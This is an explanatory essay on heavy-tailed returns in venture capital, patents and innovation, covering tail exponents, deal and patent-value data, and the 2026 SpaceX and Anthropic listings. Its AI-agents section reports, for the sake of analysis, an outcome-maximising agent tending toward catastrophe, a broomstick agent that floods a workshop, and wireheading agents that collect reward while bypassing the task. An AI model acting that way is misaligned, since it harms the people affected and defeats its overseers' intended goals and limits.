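# Power-law returns in venture capital, patents and innovation, and what they imply for AI agents

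## What are power-law returns, and why do they bear on AI agents?

In venture capital, patenting and invention, a small share of attempts produces most of the value. Economists and investors often say these returns follow a power law, a mathematical rule under which enormous results are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. The pattern matters for AI agents because companies have begun to give them research and business projects, and some safety researchers want to limit how much the agents try to achieve.

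Venture capital firms buy stakes in young private companies, and the rocket company SpaceX is among their largest successes. Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded, put about $600 million into SpaceX over nearly twenty years. When SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, the firm's stake of roughly 3% was worth more than $50 billion at the listing price (Dina, *Founders Fund's SpaceX stake is now worth over $50bn*, 2026). That is about 80 times what it invested, at least on paper. The firm invested its first $20 million in 2008 (Garfinkle, *Founders Fund, Andreessen Horowitz, Valor, and the biggest VC winners*, 2026), the year SpaceX nearly ran out of cash. Most of the venture industry would receive nothing from the listing (Garfinkle, *The SpaceX IPO marks a lopsided win for venture*, 2026).

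Investors express such results as a return multiple, the money returned divided by the money invested, so a multiple of 1x returns the stake with no profit. Sound Ventures invested $435 million in the AI company Anthropic and its stake grew to $7 billion, a multiple of about 16x, again on paper (John, *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake*, 2026). Thiel's own half-million dollars in Facebook returned around $1.1 billion, or 2,200x, according to Othman's *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (2020). An investor can lose no more than the stake, but the multiple has no upper limit. An outlier is an attempt whose payoff is many times the typical one.

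### Heavy tails, power laws and lognormals

Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* compares human heights with the populations of American towns. Heights cluster around a typical value, and the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. In the 2000 census, New York had 8 million people and Duffield, Virginia, had 52, a ratio of at least 150,000. City sizes, unlike heights, have a heavy tail, which means that very large values are far more common than under a bell curve.

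A power law, or Pareto distribution, is a particular kind of heavy tail:

P(X > x) = x^(−*a*), for x of at least 1.

The left side is the chance that a randomly chosen result X exceeds the size x. Sizes are measured in units of the smallest size at which the rule holds. The number *a* is the tail exponent, and a smaller *a* means a heavier tail. With *a* = 1.3, each tenfold increase in size cuts the chance by a factor of about 20, so about one result in 20 exceeds 10, one in 400 exceeds 100 and one in 8,000 exceeds 1,000. With *a* = 3, the factor is 1,000, so only one result in a million exceeds 100.

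The main alternative to the power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the result follows a bell curve. It arises from repeated percentage changes. Othman notes that if a start-up's value rises or falls by a random percentage each day, company values end up roughly lognormal. A lognormal tail is also heavy, but it thins out increasingly fast. If the median is 1 and the standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten, the chance of exceeding 10 is 16%, 100 is 2.3%, and 1,000 is 0.13%. Each tenfold step reduces the chance by a larger factor, first 7, then 17, then more than 40. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the power law is a straight line and the lognormal is a curve that bends downward. The two can be hard to tell apart at modest multiples, and in Othman's data on early-stage investments they separate only at around 10x.

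### When the average exists

The tail exponent *a* determines whether a distribution has a finite mean. We can see why by dividing the results into bands, each reaching twice as high as the one before: 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. Moving up a band doubles the values and divides the number of results by 2^*a*, so each band adds 2^(1−*a*) times as much to the average as the band below it. If *a* is greater than 1, these contributions shrink and add up to a finite mean of *a*/(*a* − 1). At *a* = 1.3 the mean is about 4.3, though half of all results are below 1.7. If *a* equals 1, every band adds the same amount and the total grows without limit, and it grows even faster if *a* is less than 1.

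The variance, the usual measure of spread, depends on the squares of the results. These squares quadruple from one band to the next, so each band contributes 2^(2−*a*) times as much as the one before, and the sum is finite only if *a* is greater than 2.

Any real set of investments has a finite average, since it contains finitely many finite numbers. Newman explains that when the theoretical mean is infinite, the average of one sample doesn't reliably predict the average of the next, because a single huge value occasionally dominates a sample. For *a* between 1 and 2, a true mean exists, but the standard deviation, which investors commonly use to gauge risk, has no stable value to estimate.

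### How much the top holds

The same formula gives the share of total value that the best attempts hold. To be in the top fraction q, a result must exceed a threshold t for which t^(−*a*) = q. Results above t account for t^(1−*a*) of all value, provided that *a* is greater than 1. Substituting for t gives

share of the top fraction q = q^(1 − 1/*a*).

At *a* = 1.3, the top 10% of results account for about 59% of the value and the top 1% for about 35%. At *a* = 3, those shares fall to about 22% and 5%.

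| Tail exponent *a* | Mean | Variance | Chance of exceeding 10 | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | infinite | 7.9% | 81% | 66% |
| 1.3 | 4.3 | infinite | 5.0% | 59% | 35% |
| 2 | 2 | infinite | 1.0% | 32% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.5 | finite | 0.1% | 22% | 5% |

Measured concentration is often at the heavy end of this range. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) found that the top 10% accounted for between 48% and 93% of the returns in eight data sets on inventions and innovations. An exact power law would need a tail exponent between roughly 1.03 and 1.47 to produce these shares.

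The formula does not fit the lowest returns. Many investments lose money, and few distributions follow a power law across their whole range, so analysts usually fit it only above some minimum. The shares in the table then apply only to the winners, meaning the attempts above that minimum. Suppose that half of all attempts return nothing and the rest follow a power law with *a* = 1.3. The top 10% of all attempts are then the top 20% of the winners, and their share of total returns rises from 59% to about 69%.

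### Two conventions for the exponent

Published exponents cause confusion because authors use two conventions that differ by 1. The tail exponent, *a*, describes how the chance of exceeding x falls as x grows, in proportion to x^(−*a*). Many fitting programs instead report the density exponent, which describes how common results are near x. Differentiating x^(−*a*) gives a density proportional to x^(−(*a*+1)), so the density exponent is *a* + 1.

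Othman's estimate for early-stage investments, about 2.3, is a density exponent, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 1.3. A reader who mistook 2.3 for the tail exponent would conclude that the variance is finite and that the top 10% of winners hold 27% of the value, rather than the 59% implied by the fitted curve. The surest way to tell which exponent an author is using is to check the value at which they say the mean becomes infinite. This is 2 for a density exponent, as in Othman and Newman, and 1 for a tail exponent, as in *Power-laws in economy and finance*, a review of physicists' work on markets. All exponents below are tail exponents unless otherwise noted.

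Even with the convention settled, the exponent is hard to estimate accurately. The common method, drawing a straight line through a logarithmic chart, gives biased answers. Newman tried one version on a million artificial numbers with a density exponent of 2.5 and got 2.26. For the tail exponent *a*, the formula Newman recommends amounts to dividing each result by the minimum, averaging the natural logarithms and taking the reciprocal. The standard error is *a* divided by the square root of the number of results, which is 0.13 for 100 winning investments and an estimate of 1.3. Within one standard error of that estimate, the implied share of the top 1% ranges from 51% at *a* = 1.17 to 25% at *a* = 1.43.

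### The question about AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions, for instance by writing, testing and revising software. The case for limiting such agents starts from the difficulty of writing down what people want. A designer has to give the agent an approximate objective instead, and an agent that pursues it far enough may find a way to score well that nobody intended. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) set out conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed measure of outcomes tends towards catastrophe. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The agent would need to be competent to do serious harm, because the grid runs as well as before if it does nothing, and it will struggle to get even one code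 change accepted if it acts at random. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities to the right level both averts the catastrophe and yields valuable results.

Power-law returns complicate this case. If most of the value in a field comes from rare, extreme results, a firm may fear that a limited agent will miss them. It may then prefer an open-ended agent, one that keeps pursuing more value with no preset stopping point, budget or scope. Do open-ended agents have an advantage when returns follow a power law, or can many limited attempts capture most of the same value?

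Much depends on what the limit applies to, and discussions of "limited" AI often run four things together:

- Money: how much the agent may spend, including on computing power.
- Time: when it must stop.
- Scope: which tools, data and sub-goals it may use or pursue.
- Outcome: the level of success beyond which it gives no weight to doing better.

A bounded bet limits the money, time or scope of an attempt but not its payoff. Thiel made a bounded bet on Facebook when he risked half a million dollars on an investment that returned 2,200 times that amount. An outcome cap limits the payoff itself. If Thiel's return had been capped at 10x, he would have had no reason to prefer an investment that could return 2,200x to one that could return 10x.

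AI companies already write bounded bets into their rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, requires an agreed scope for autonomous work. The scope sets which sub-goals the assistant may pursue and which side effects are acceptable, such as time or money spent, and it must include a shutdown timer. In one example, the assistant plans a business trip to London and proposes a $4,000 budget, a 24-hour deadline and the use of one saved travel account. The rules on scope don't limit how good the trip may be.

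Capping the score an outcome can earn does not by itself limit an agent's effort. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice". Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. It can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full, since its cameras or memory might be faulty, and one more bucket always raises the probability a little. If it maximises its expected score, it therefore keeps pouring until the workshop floods. It could stop if it instead accepted any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, but that rule would still permit a plan that floods the workshop unless the designer separately forbids excess effort.

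Capping an agent's reward does not guarantee that it does the task. The agent may still *wirehead*, which means collecting the reward signal while bypassing the task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports wireheading in agents that were rewarded for relieving an internal need, which limited their total reward over a run to the size of the need they started with.

One view is that power-law returns favour open-ended agents. At a tail exponent of 1.3, the 5% of results that exceed ten times the minimum hold half of all the value, and an agent that settles for a good result has no reason to look for them. A fixed budget or deadline could also end a project before it succeeds, as could have happened to SpaceX in 2008. Venture investors often talk this way; one told Othman that a billion-dollar sale was about ten times too small. On this view, competition pushes firms towards agents without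 limits, whatever safety researchers advise. Google DeepMind researchers, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also expect agents that settle for "good enough" to perform significantly worse, though they do not discuss power laws.

The other answer is that a portfolio of bounded bets captures most of the same value. If many attempts run at once, each with a small budget and an uncapped payoff, nobody needs to know in advance which will be the outlier. The funder pays for each project in steps and decides after each one whether to continue, so more money reaches the attempts that show promise. Founders Fund first invested $20 million in SpaceX and added the rest over later rounds. A person or institution could fund an AI agent the same way, keeping its budget limited and deciding at each step whether to renew it. The same Google DeepMind researchers judge that confining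 AI systems to well-scoped tasks with set resources arguably gives up little value, since inventing a cure for a disease requires deep expertise but rarely full autonomy.

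## How concentrated are venture capital returns?

A venture capital fund pools money from outside investors, mostly endowments, pension funds and wealthy individuals, and its managers use it to buy stakes in startups. The outside investors have no say in which startups the managers pick. The fund turns a stake into cash at an exit, when another company buys the startup or the startup lists its shares on a stock market in an initial public offering (IPO). Many startups close before either happens. *The risk and return of venture capital* (Cochrane, 2005) reports that managers often charge 2–3% a year and keep 20–30% of the profits.

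### Returns deal by deal

In 1999 the venture firm Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in Google. By the time Sequoia sold in 2005, its investment was worth more than $4 billion, or 320 times the cost. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) compared that result with those of all the American startups in a large commercial database that received their first early-stage round between 1985 and 2009. For each startup, they divided the gross return at exit by the total that venture investors had put in. About 55% of the startups ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the group's gross return.

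The same article cites a 2010 finding by Sahlman that eleven early-stage venture firms had lost money on 64% of their investments, while the 8% that returned more than 5x generated about 60% of the gross return. It also gives figures for one large, successful firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. That firm lost money on about 60% of its investments and made more than 5x on 10%.

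Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, shared its records of hundreds of funds since 1985 with a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Dixon (2015), in *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital*, reports that about 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the returns. Those investments received only 4.5% of the money, so each dollar in them earned roughly 32 times as much as a dollar in the rest. The concentration therefore came from high multiples rather than unusually large cheques. Dixon also found that the best funds lost money on a larger share of their investments than good funds did, but made up for it with bigger successes. Their investments that returned more than 10x averaged almost 70x, compared with about 20x at the good funds.

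Correlation Ventures, a venture capital firm, compiled the results of more than 21,000 financings up to 2013. Of these, 65% returned less than the amount invested, and only 10% returned 5x or more. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) compares these results with a common rule of thumb among venture investors, that a third of companies fail, a third roughly return the money and a third do well.

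| Data | Lost money | Best performers | Their share of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| US startups first funded 1985–2009 | 55% | 6% returned over 5x | about 50% |
| Sahlman's eleven early-stage firms | 64% | 8% returned over 5x | about 60% |
| Horsley Bridge, hundreds of funds since 1985 | – | top 6% | about 60% |
| Correlation Ventures, 21,000 financings to 2013 | 65% | 10% returned 5x or more, 4% returned 10x or more | – |

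*How Concentrated Is Value Creation in Venture Capital?*, by the investment adviser Cambridge Associates, disputes an industry belief that only ten deals a year matter. The firm examined the 100 investments with the largest gains in each year and found that, on average, deals outside the top ten had created most of the value. Together, those other deals returned 8.5x on average. But even 100 deals is a small share of the total. In 2010, 2,749 American companies received venture money, so 100 would be less than 4% of them and ten less than 0.4%. The Cambridge figures rule out the most extreme claim about concentration but are consistent with the others.

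The formula for the share held by the top fraction gives a rough tail exponent for these results. Among the startups first funded in 1985–2009, the top 6% make up about 13% of those that did not lose money. If that 13% produced half of the value, *a* is about 1.5. Sahlman's figures also give about 1.5. Including the small sums that the losing startups returned lowers both estimates slightly, bringing them closer to the 1.3 that Othman fitted to early-stage investments on AngelList.

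### Missing exits and interested parties

All of these datasets are incomplete. Buyers often don't disclose what they paid for a startup, and some startups linger for years without raising money, selling or formally closing. Kerr and colleagues assumed that an acquisition without a reported price had returned 1.5 times the investment, and that a company with no new funding for three years was worth a quarter of what investors had put in. The first assumption is generous, because they believed that most of these acquisitions were fire sales. Generous assumptions make the winners' share of returns look smaller by crediting failures with money that investors probably never received. The results held even when the researchers valued the missing cases at twice the investment on average, which they considered implausible.

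Cochrane's data had wider gaps. They covered 16,613 financing rounds in 7,765 companies between 1987 and June 2000. About 21% of the rounds led to an IPO, 20% to an acquisition and 9% to a closure, and nearly half were in companies that were still private when the data ended. Cochrane could calculate a return for about three quarters of the IPOs but little more than a quarter of the acquisitions, so only 22% of all rounds had a measured return from either. The database also had errors. For example, it missed every Yahoo round after the first, which made later investors' money look like profit for the earliest ones.

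Failures are more likely than successes to be missing from a database, which makes average returns look too high and concentration look too low. For example, if a fifth of all startups returned nothing and left no record, a group that made up 6% of recorded startups and produced half of the returns would be only 4.8% of all startups.

The results also depend on whether the data count financings or companies. Correlation Ventures counted financings, so a company that raised money four times appears four times. Companies that reach a fourth round are a select group. In Cochrane's data, 31% of fourth-round investments led to an IPO, compared with 17% of first-round ones. Later investors also pay more for their shares, and Cochrane found that average returns fell steadily from the first round to the fourth. Kerr and colleagues avoid the double counting by combining all the money that went into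 a company, but this hides the difference between an early backer who made 300x and a late one who made 3x.

Valuations of companies that haven't exited are less reliable still. Jay Ritter, an economist at the University of Florida who tracks IPOs, points out that venture funds have a lot of freedom in valuing what they own. A fund can leave a struggling company at its old price while marking a successful one up to the market price, which inflates the fund's overall return. 鲍 reports this warning in *三家AI公司估值超5万亿美元、超过45年科技IPO首日估值总和，VC“分散投资”逻辑正在失效*. The same article cites an estimate from the data firm PitchBook that the world's "unicorns", unlisted startups valued at $1 billion or more, are worth $5.3 trillion at the prices of their latest funding rounds, though nobody knows how much of that investors will collect. The two academic studies largely avoid this problem because they measure returns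 at exits instead of relying on funds' own valuations.

Several of the other figures come from firms with a commercial interest in the results. Andreessen Horowitz raises venture funds, and people will be more patient with those funds if they expect frequent losses. Cambridge Associates advises clients on choosing fund managers, and its advice is worth more if good deals are spread among many firms. Levine invests alongside Correlation Ventures. Horsley Bridge's records cover only funds that it chose to back. Still, the commercial figures are close to the academic ones, and the most likely errors in the records understate concentration more than they overstate it. It seems safe to conclude that more than half of venture investments lose money and that fewer than one in ten produce about half or more of the gross return.

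### What the average investment earns

The average return is much harder to estimate than the concentration. In Cochrane's raw data, the average return from investment to IPO or acquisition was 698%. But companies tend to go public or find a buyer after they have done well, so the measured returns come mostly from successes. In Cochrane's extreme example, if startups went public only when their value had grown tenfold, every measured return would be tenfold, however many startups failed. We couldn't judge an investor's prospects from those returns alone, but we could use the share of startups that went public each year to learn how often a tenfold gain occurs.

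Cochrane applies this idea by assuming that a company's chance of raising money or exiting rises smoothly with its value, and that its chance of closing rises as its value falls. He then finds the distribution of returns that best explains both the measured gains and the timing of exits. The resulting average return is still very high, at 59% a year. But the average *logarithmic* return, which is closer to what a typical investment earns, was only 15% a year, about the same as for the S&P 500 index of large American companies in that period.

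The gap between the two averages comes from volatility. In a lognormal distribution, a wider spread raises the mean even if the median stays the same. If the median investment holds its value and log returns have a standard deviation of 1, the mean gain is 65%. Cochrane estimated an annual standard deviation of 0.89 for venture investments.

Cochrane found that a lognormal distribution described venture returns well. With the estimated standard deviation of 0.89 a year, a lognormal would put about half of all value in the top 6% of investments after three years, and about two thirds after five years. That is as concentrated as the returns in the deal records. Figures such as "6% of deals produced half of the returns" are therefore good evidence of a heavy tail, but they do little to show that returns follow a power law.

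Outside investors receive less than these gross figures suggest. Levine calculated from Correlation Ventures' numbers that a fund that invested $100 million with average results would collect about $206 million before fees. If the managers also charge $2 million a year for ten years, the investors pay in $120 million. If the managers then keep 20% of the profit, the investors end up with about $189 million, or 1.6 times what they paid. With the highest fees in the range Cochrane gives, they end up with 1.4 times what they paid. Fees affect whether a fund is worth joining, though they hardly affect how concentrated returns are across deals. Cochrane cites a study by Kaplan and Schoar in which the average venture fund returned about the same as the S&P 500.

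Founders face the same skewed odds, but each has only one company. Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, compared what founders of venture-backed companies received over two decades with the pay from a safe salaried job. A founder typically accepts a below-market salary in return for a share of the company's value at exit. Hall and Woodward calculated the certainty equivalent of this gamble, which is the guaranteed sum that a founder would find equally attractive. For a risk-averse founder, this sum is less than the average payoff, and the gap widens as the average depends more on a few enormous successes.

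The terms of venture deals probably make founders' payoffs even more uneven than investors'. Venture funds usually hold preferred shares, while founders and managers hold common shares. If a company sells for a low price, the preferred shareholders get their money back first. If investors have put in $50 million and the company sells for $40 million, the investors can take all of it.

### Is venture capital different from the stock market?

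A diversified index is a misleading benchmark for single startups because it averages away its members' ups and downs. Cochrane therefore compared venture investments with the shares of very small companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange over the same years. These shares also had high average returns, with a standard deviation above 100% a year. The average return not explained by movements in the wider market was 53% for the small shares and 32% for venture investments. The two groups didn't rise and fall together closely enough for one to account for the other, but Cochrane still concluded that there was "little that is special about venture capital per se".

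This evidence suggests that small, risky companies produce large, lopsided payoffs whether or not venture funds own them. Venture capital differs in how investors gain access to the winners. A mutual fund can buy a listed company's shares at any time, including after the company has begun to succeed. Kerr and colleagues point out that a venture firm generally has to invest early to earn the chance to invest more later. It must also commit large sums to shares it cannot easily sell. Missing an outlier is therefore harder to correct in venture capital than in the stock market.

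### The listings of 2026

Two companies that listed in 2026 are so large that they distort any comparison with earlier exits. SpaceX was worth $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in June, and Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day in November (Marketplace, *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Together they were worth about $3.85 trillion, nearly as much as the $4.07 trillion total first-day value of all 3,365 American technology companies that went public between 1980 and 2025 (Ritter, *Initial Public Offerings*, 2026). The median of those earlier companies was worth $216 million and the mean was $1.2 billion, so first-day values were already very uneven before 2026.

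In September the financier Steve Rattner published a chart that added OpenAI at $1.2 trillion and put the three companies well ahead of the other 3,365. Colliander (2026), in *Tre AI-bolag slår 45 år av börsnoteringar*, criticized the chart because OpenAI hadn't listed, its $1.2 trillion was a private valuation still under discussion, and the figures weren't adjusted for inflation. The main problem was that the chart compared mature companies with young ones, since Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google were all small when they went public.

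The first two faults are easy to correct. Ritter estimates that all 9,343 American IPOs from 1980 to 2025, across all industries, had a combined first-day value of $12.5 trillion in 2025 dollars. The count excludes some kinds of listing, such as those of shell companies and property trusts. SpaceX and Anthropic together equal about 31% of that sum. This comparison still doesn't account for the difference in age. Marketplace's *Why have IPOs gotten so huge?* (2026) explains that companies can now raise so much money privately that they often wait longer and grow larger before they list. Growth that once benefited anyone who held the shares on the stock market now happens before listing and benefits venture funds and other private investors.

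The Anthropic gains are much less exceptional when measured as multiples of the money invested. At the IPO price of $83 a share, Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners each owned about $25 billion of Anthropic, and Bessemer Venture Partners owned about $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). Yet *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) names only four venture firms whose stakes were worth more than ten times their cost, and neither Lightspeed nor Bessemer is among them. By comparison, Sequoia made 320x on Google. AI companies need so much money that many of their backers invest huge sums at high valuations. In the first five months of 2026, four rounds by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI took 86% of all late-stage venture money (Garfinkle, 2026, *As mega-funds grab 72% of all capital raised*). A dataset that sorts deals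 by multiple would therefore count much of the Anthropic money among the ordinary successes, even though it would be far larger in dollars than nearly everything else.

Most of these gains also exist only on paper. Newly listed companies usually have a lockup, a period in which existing owners may not sell. Anthropic was unusual in letting many employees and investors sell immediately, Ritter told Tully (2026) in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about*. Early staff sold $25 billion of stock, but the venture firms have been slower to sell, judging by the title of The Information's *Why Anthropic's VC Investors Aren't Letting Go*. The value of what they kept has swung widely with Anthropic's share price, which opened at $111.50 on November 19, fell below $83 within about a week and reached a new high of $123.20 by December 4. A stake worth $25 billion at the IPO price would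 have been worth $37 billion at that high.

Cochrane therefore valued shares at the IPO price, to avoid confusing the return on a venture investment with the market's early enthusiasm. Past listings support that caution. Colliander cites Ritter's finding that the average new stock trailed the market by 20 percentage points over its first three years. Companies valued at more than 40 times their annual revenue trailed it by 58 points. SpaceX went public at about 94 times its annual revenue.

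## How concentrated is the value of patents?

A startup usually combines many ideas, so startup returns are a poor measure of how much value varies between single inventions. Patent values are a better measure. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited period, now usually up to twenty years. Owners seldom sell their patents, so most patents have no market price. Economists instead infer a patent's value from the fees its owner pays to keep it, the owner's own estimate or royalty income, the owner's share price, or the number of later patents that cite it. Estimates from these methods differ most for the most valuable patents.

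### Renewal fees

In most countries the owner must pay a fee every year to keep a patent in force. Schankerman and Pakes (1985), in *Estimates of the Value of Patent Rights in European Countries*, used these payments to value almost all the patents taken out in the United Kingdom, France and Germany after 1950. They assumed that an owner stops paying once the patent earns less in a year than the fee. If a patent starts out earning r a year and its earnings shrink by a fraction d each year as rivals catch up, the owner renews it at age t only if

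r(1 − d)^t ≥ the fee at age t.

For British patents applied for in 1970, the researchers estimated that earnings shrank by 19% a year. Suppose the renewal fee at age ten were $100 and 60% of patents had lapsed by then. Then 60% of patents would have started out earning less than about $820 a year. Each age gives another point on the distribution of initial earnings, and they looked for the curve that best fit all the points.

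In Britain and France, more than half of all patents lapsed by age eight and only a quarter survived past age thirteen, even though renewal fees were modest, so most patents earned their owners very little. Among patents applied for in 1970 and still in force at age five, the median was worth $1,861 in the UK, $897 in France and $5,710 in Germany, in 1980 dollars. The means were several times higher, at $6,963, $6,656 and $19,124. We estimate from Schankerman and Pakes's percentiles that the top 10% of these patents held about 62% of the value in the UK, 75% in France and 60% in Germany.

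Patent value looks least concentrated in Germany partly because the German patent office granted only about 35% of applications, compared with 83% in the UK and 93% in France. If we count every application and treat those that failed or lapsed before age five as worthless, the top 10% of applications accounted for roughly 85% of the value in Germany, 80% in France and 70% in the UK.

The method reveals little about the most valuable patents because their owners all pay every fee until the patent expires. A patent that earns $10,000 a year and one that earns $10 million have the same renewal record, which shows only that both earned more than the last fee. Schankerman and Pakes estimated this tail by assuming that initial earnings are lognormal and extending the fitted curve. The lognormal fit the renewal rates better than a power law did, but they caution that a good overall fit doesn't guarantee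 a good fit in the tail. When they discarded the last one, two and three years of renewals as a check, the British mean moved from $6,963 to between $6,686 and $9,176, so it doesn't depend heavily on those years. But this kind of check can't show how earnings are distributed above the largest fee that anyone had to pay.

### Owners' estimates, royalties and drug profits

Researchers can also ask owners what their patents are worth. *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) used surveys and interviews about 772 German patents filed in 1977. The owners had paid every renewal fee, DM 16,075 in all, until the patents expired in 1995, so renewal data can't be used to distinguish their values. The top 10% of these patents accounted for 88% of the total value.

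One patent was worth about a billion marks, or hundreds of millions of dollars. Under the curve that Schankerman and Pakes fitted to German patent renewals, only one patent in a hundred was worth more than $208,000, and a value in the hundreds of millions would practically never occur. The difference is probably due in part to how value is defined. A renewal decision depends on what legal protection adds for someone who already has the invention, whereas an owner's valuation of a patent may include the invention itself. Even so, the gap is so wide that the curve, when extended to such high values, probably greatly underestimates how often they occur.

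| Data | Cases | Share of top 10% | Tail exponent, most valuable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents held to full term | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| US-origin patents, also held to full term in Germany | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard's licensed patent bundles, 1977–1995 | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Six universities' licensed bundles, each year 1991–1994 | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
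| New drugs, 1980–1984 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

Surveys depend on memory and judgement, and the answers change with the wording of the question. They can also be vague about the most valuable patents, where precision matters most. For the US-origin patents, the highest category of value had no upper limit, so Scherer and colleagues had to assume an average for it. The top 10% of patents held 81% of the total value if that average was $200 million, and 85% if it was $250 million.

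Royalties are actual payments, so they don't rely on guesswork. But the university figures leave out inventions that no company licensed, and including them would make the distribution even more unequal. The figures for the six universities also cover one year at a time, which may exaggerate concentration, because an invention that earns nothing in one year may have earned well five years earlier. Harvard's royalties, added up over 18 years, are somewhat less concentrated.

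Value is less concentrated among the new drugs, with about half of it in the top 10%. A drug is a whole product and often has several patents, so good and bad patents average out within it. Startups are also bundles of inventions, and in two samples of venture investments from the same article, the top 10% held 59% and 62% of the value. The drug figures probably understate the concentration, because they cover only drugs that reached the market and because the original researchers estimated profits by applying the same margin to every drug's sales. If best-selling drugs earned higher margins, as Scherer and colleagues think plausible, the true profits were more concentrated.

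The table's last column gives the slope of a line fitted to roughly the most valuable quarter of each sample. Every exponent for patents and royalties is below 1, and a true power law with an exponent that low has an infinite mean. These estimates are rough, because Scherer and colleagues fitted lines to logarithmic charts, a method Newman found to be biased. The two drug exponents are also based on only 23 and 17 drugs, which gives a standard error of around 0.3, so we can't be confident that they exceed 1. Scherer and colleagues think a lognormal describes most of their samples better than a power law. Which distribution is right matters most for investors who try to spread their risk.

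The potential profits themselves have to be very unequal to produce anything like the observed concentration, since a high failure rate would not be enough. Scherer and colleagues ran a simulation based on the economist Edwin Mansfield's earlier findings on research projects at 16 companies. On average, 57% of those projects met their technical goals, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those earned an adequate return, so 27% succeeded at every stage. The 156 simulated firms all had the same potential profit, but their chances at each stage varied around these averages. The top 10% of firms received only 24% of the total.

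### Stock-market reactions

Surveys and royalty records cover hundreds of patents. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, valued 1.8 million American patents granted to listed companies between 1926 and 2010. They inferred each value from the movement of the company's share price when the patent office granted the patent:

1. The US patent office issues patents on Tuesdays. The researchers take the return on the company's shares from Tuesday to Thursday and subtract the return on the whole stock market. Call the result R.
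2. They treat R as the sum of two parts, the value of the patent as a fraction of the company's value (v) and unrelated news. They assume that v is never negative and follows the right half of a bell curve centred on zero. Unrelated news follows a full bell curve with standard deviation s.
3. They compare grant days with other days. Squared returns are about 1.5% larger when a patent arrives, which leads them to set δ, the patent's share of the variation, at 0.0145.
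4. They calculate the average v among all the combinations of patent value and news that could have produced R. This average is √δ · s · (u + φ(u)/Φ(u)), where u = √δ · R/s, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at u and Φ is the area to its left.
5. They multiply by the company's market value and divide by the number of patents it received that day. Investors already expected a grant with a probability of about 56%, so the price moves by only 44% of the patent's value. The last step is therefore to divide by 0.44.

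If a company worth $10 billion receives one patent and s is 4%, the formula values the patent at about $87 million when the company's shares match the market over the three days. If the shares beat the market by 10%, the value rises to only about $100 million, and if they trail it by 10%, the value falls to only about $76 million. The value changes so little because the formula attributes nearly all of any price movement to other news. For a company worth $1 billion, the same percentage movements would give a tenth of these values.

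Kogan and colleagues' estimates have a median of $3.2 million and a mean of $10.4 million in 1982 dollars, and the top 1% exceed $121 million. They concede that the average seems a bit high, comparing it with Giuri and colleagues' survey of 7,752 European patents, in which inventors valued about 68% at less than €1 million. The percentiles of the Kogan estimates imply that the top 10% of patents held about 62% of the value, a much smaller share than in the German survey.

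Even that inequality seems to come mostly from differences between companies. The estimated effect of a grant, as a fraction of the company's value, has a median of 0.27% and a 99th percentile of 1.07%, only four times as much. In dollars, the 99th percentile is 38 times the median, because the dollar estimate multiplies that fraction by the company's market value and divides by the number of patents granted that day.

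*Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method tends to undervalue the best patents and overvalue the worst. Each estimate is an average over the patent values that could lie behind a given price movement, and averages vary less than the values that go into them. The estimates therefore have the right mean but too little spread. In the paper's simulation, the variance of the estimates was about a tenth of the variance of the true values, and the right tail shrank. The simulation drew the true values from the half bell curve that the method assumes, which has a thin tail. If real values have a heavy tail, the method probably shrinks it more.

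An example from Kogan and colleagues shows how much their method can understate a patent's value. In August 1990 a biotechnology company called Genex received a patent on a type of engineered protein, and within three days its shares beat the market by 67%. The researchers searched the press and found no other news likely to explain the rise. Yet if returns from unrelated news had a standard deviation of 4% to 10%, their formula would value the patent at only 2–3% of the company's value.

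Kogan and colleagues tried other distributions, including one with a very heavy tail, and the new estimates of the patents' effect on returns had a correlation of 84–89% with the old ones. That is good evidence that the method ranks patents consistently, but the estimates could still differ greatly in the tail.

The compression also affects comparisons between kinds of patents. In *Revisiting the Private Value of Scientific Inventions* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, Arora and colleagues compared patents that draw on scientific research with other patents. The average difference in value was $4.6 million under the original method and $7 million when they allowed the two kinds to have different distributions.

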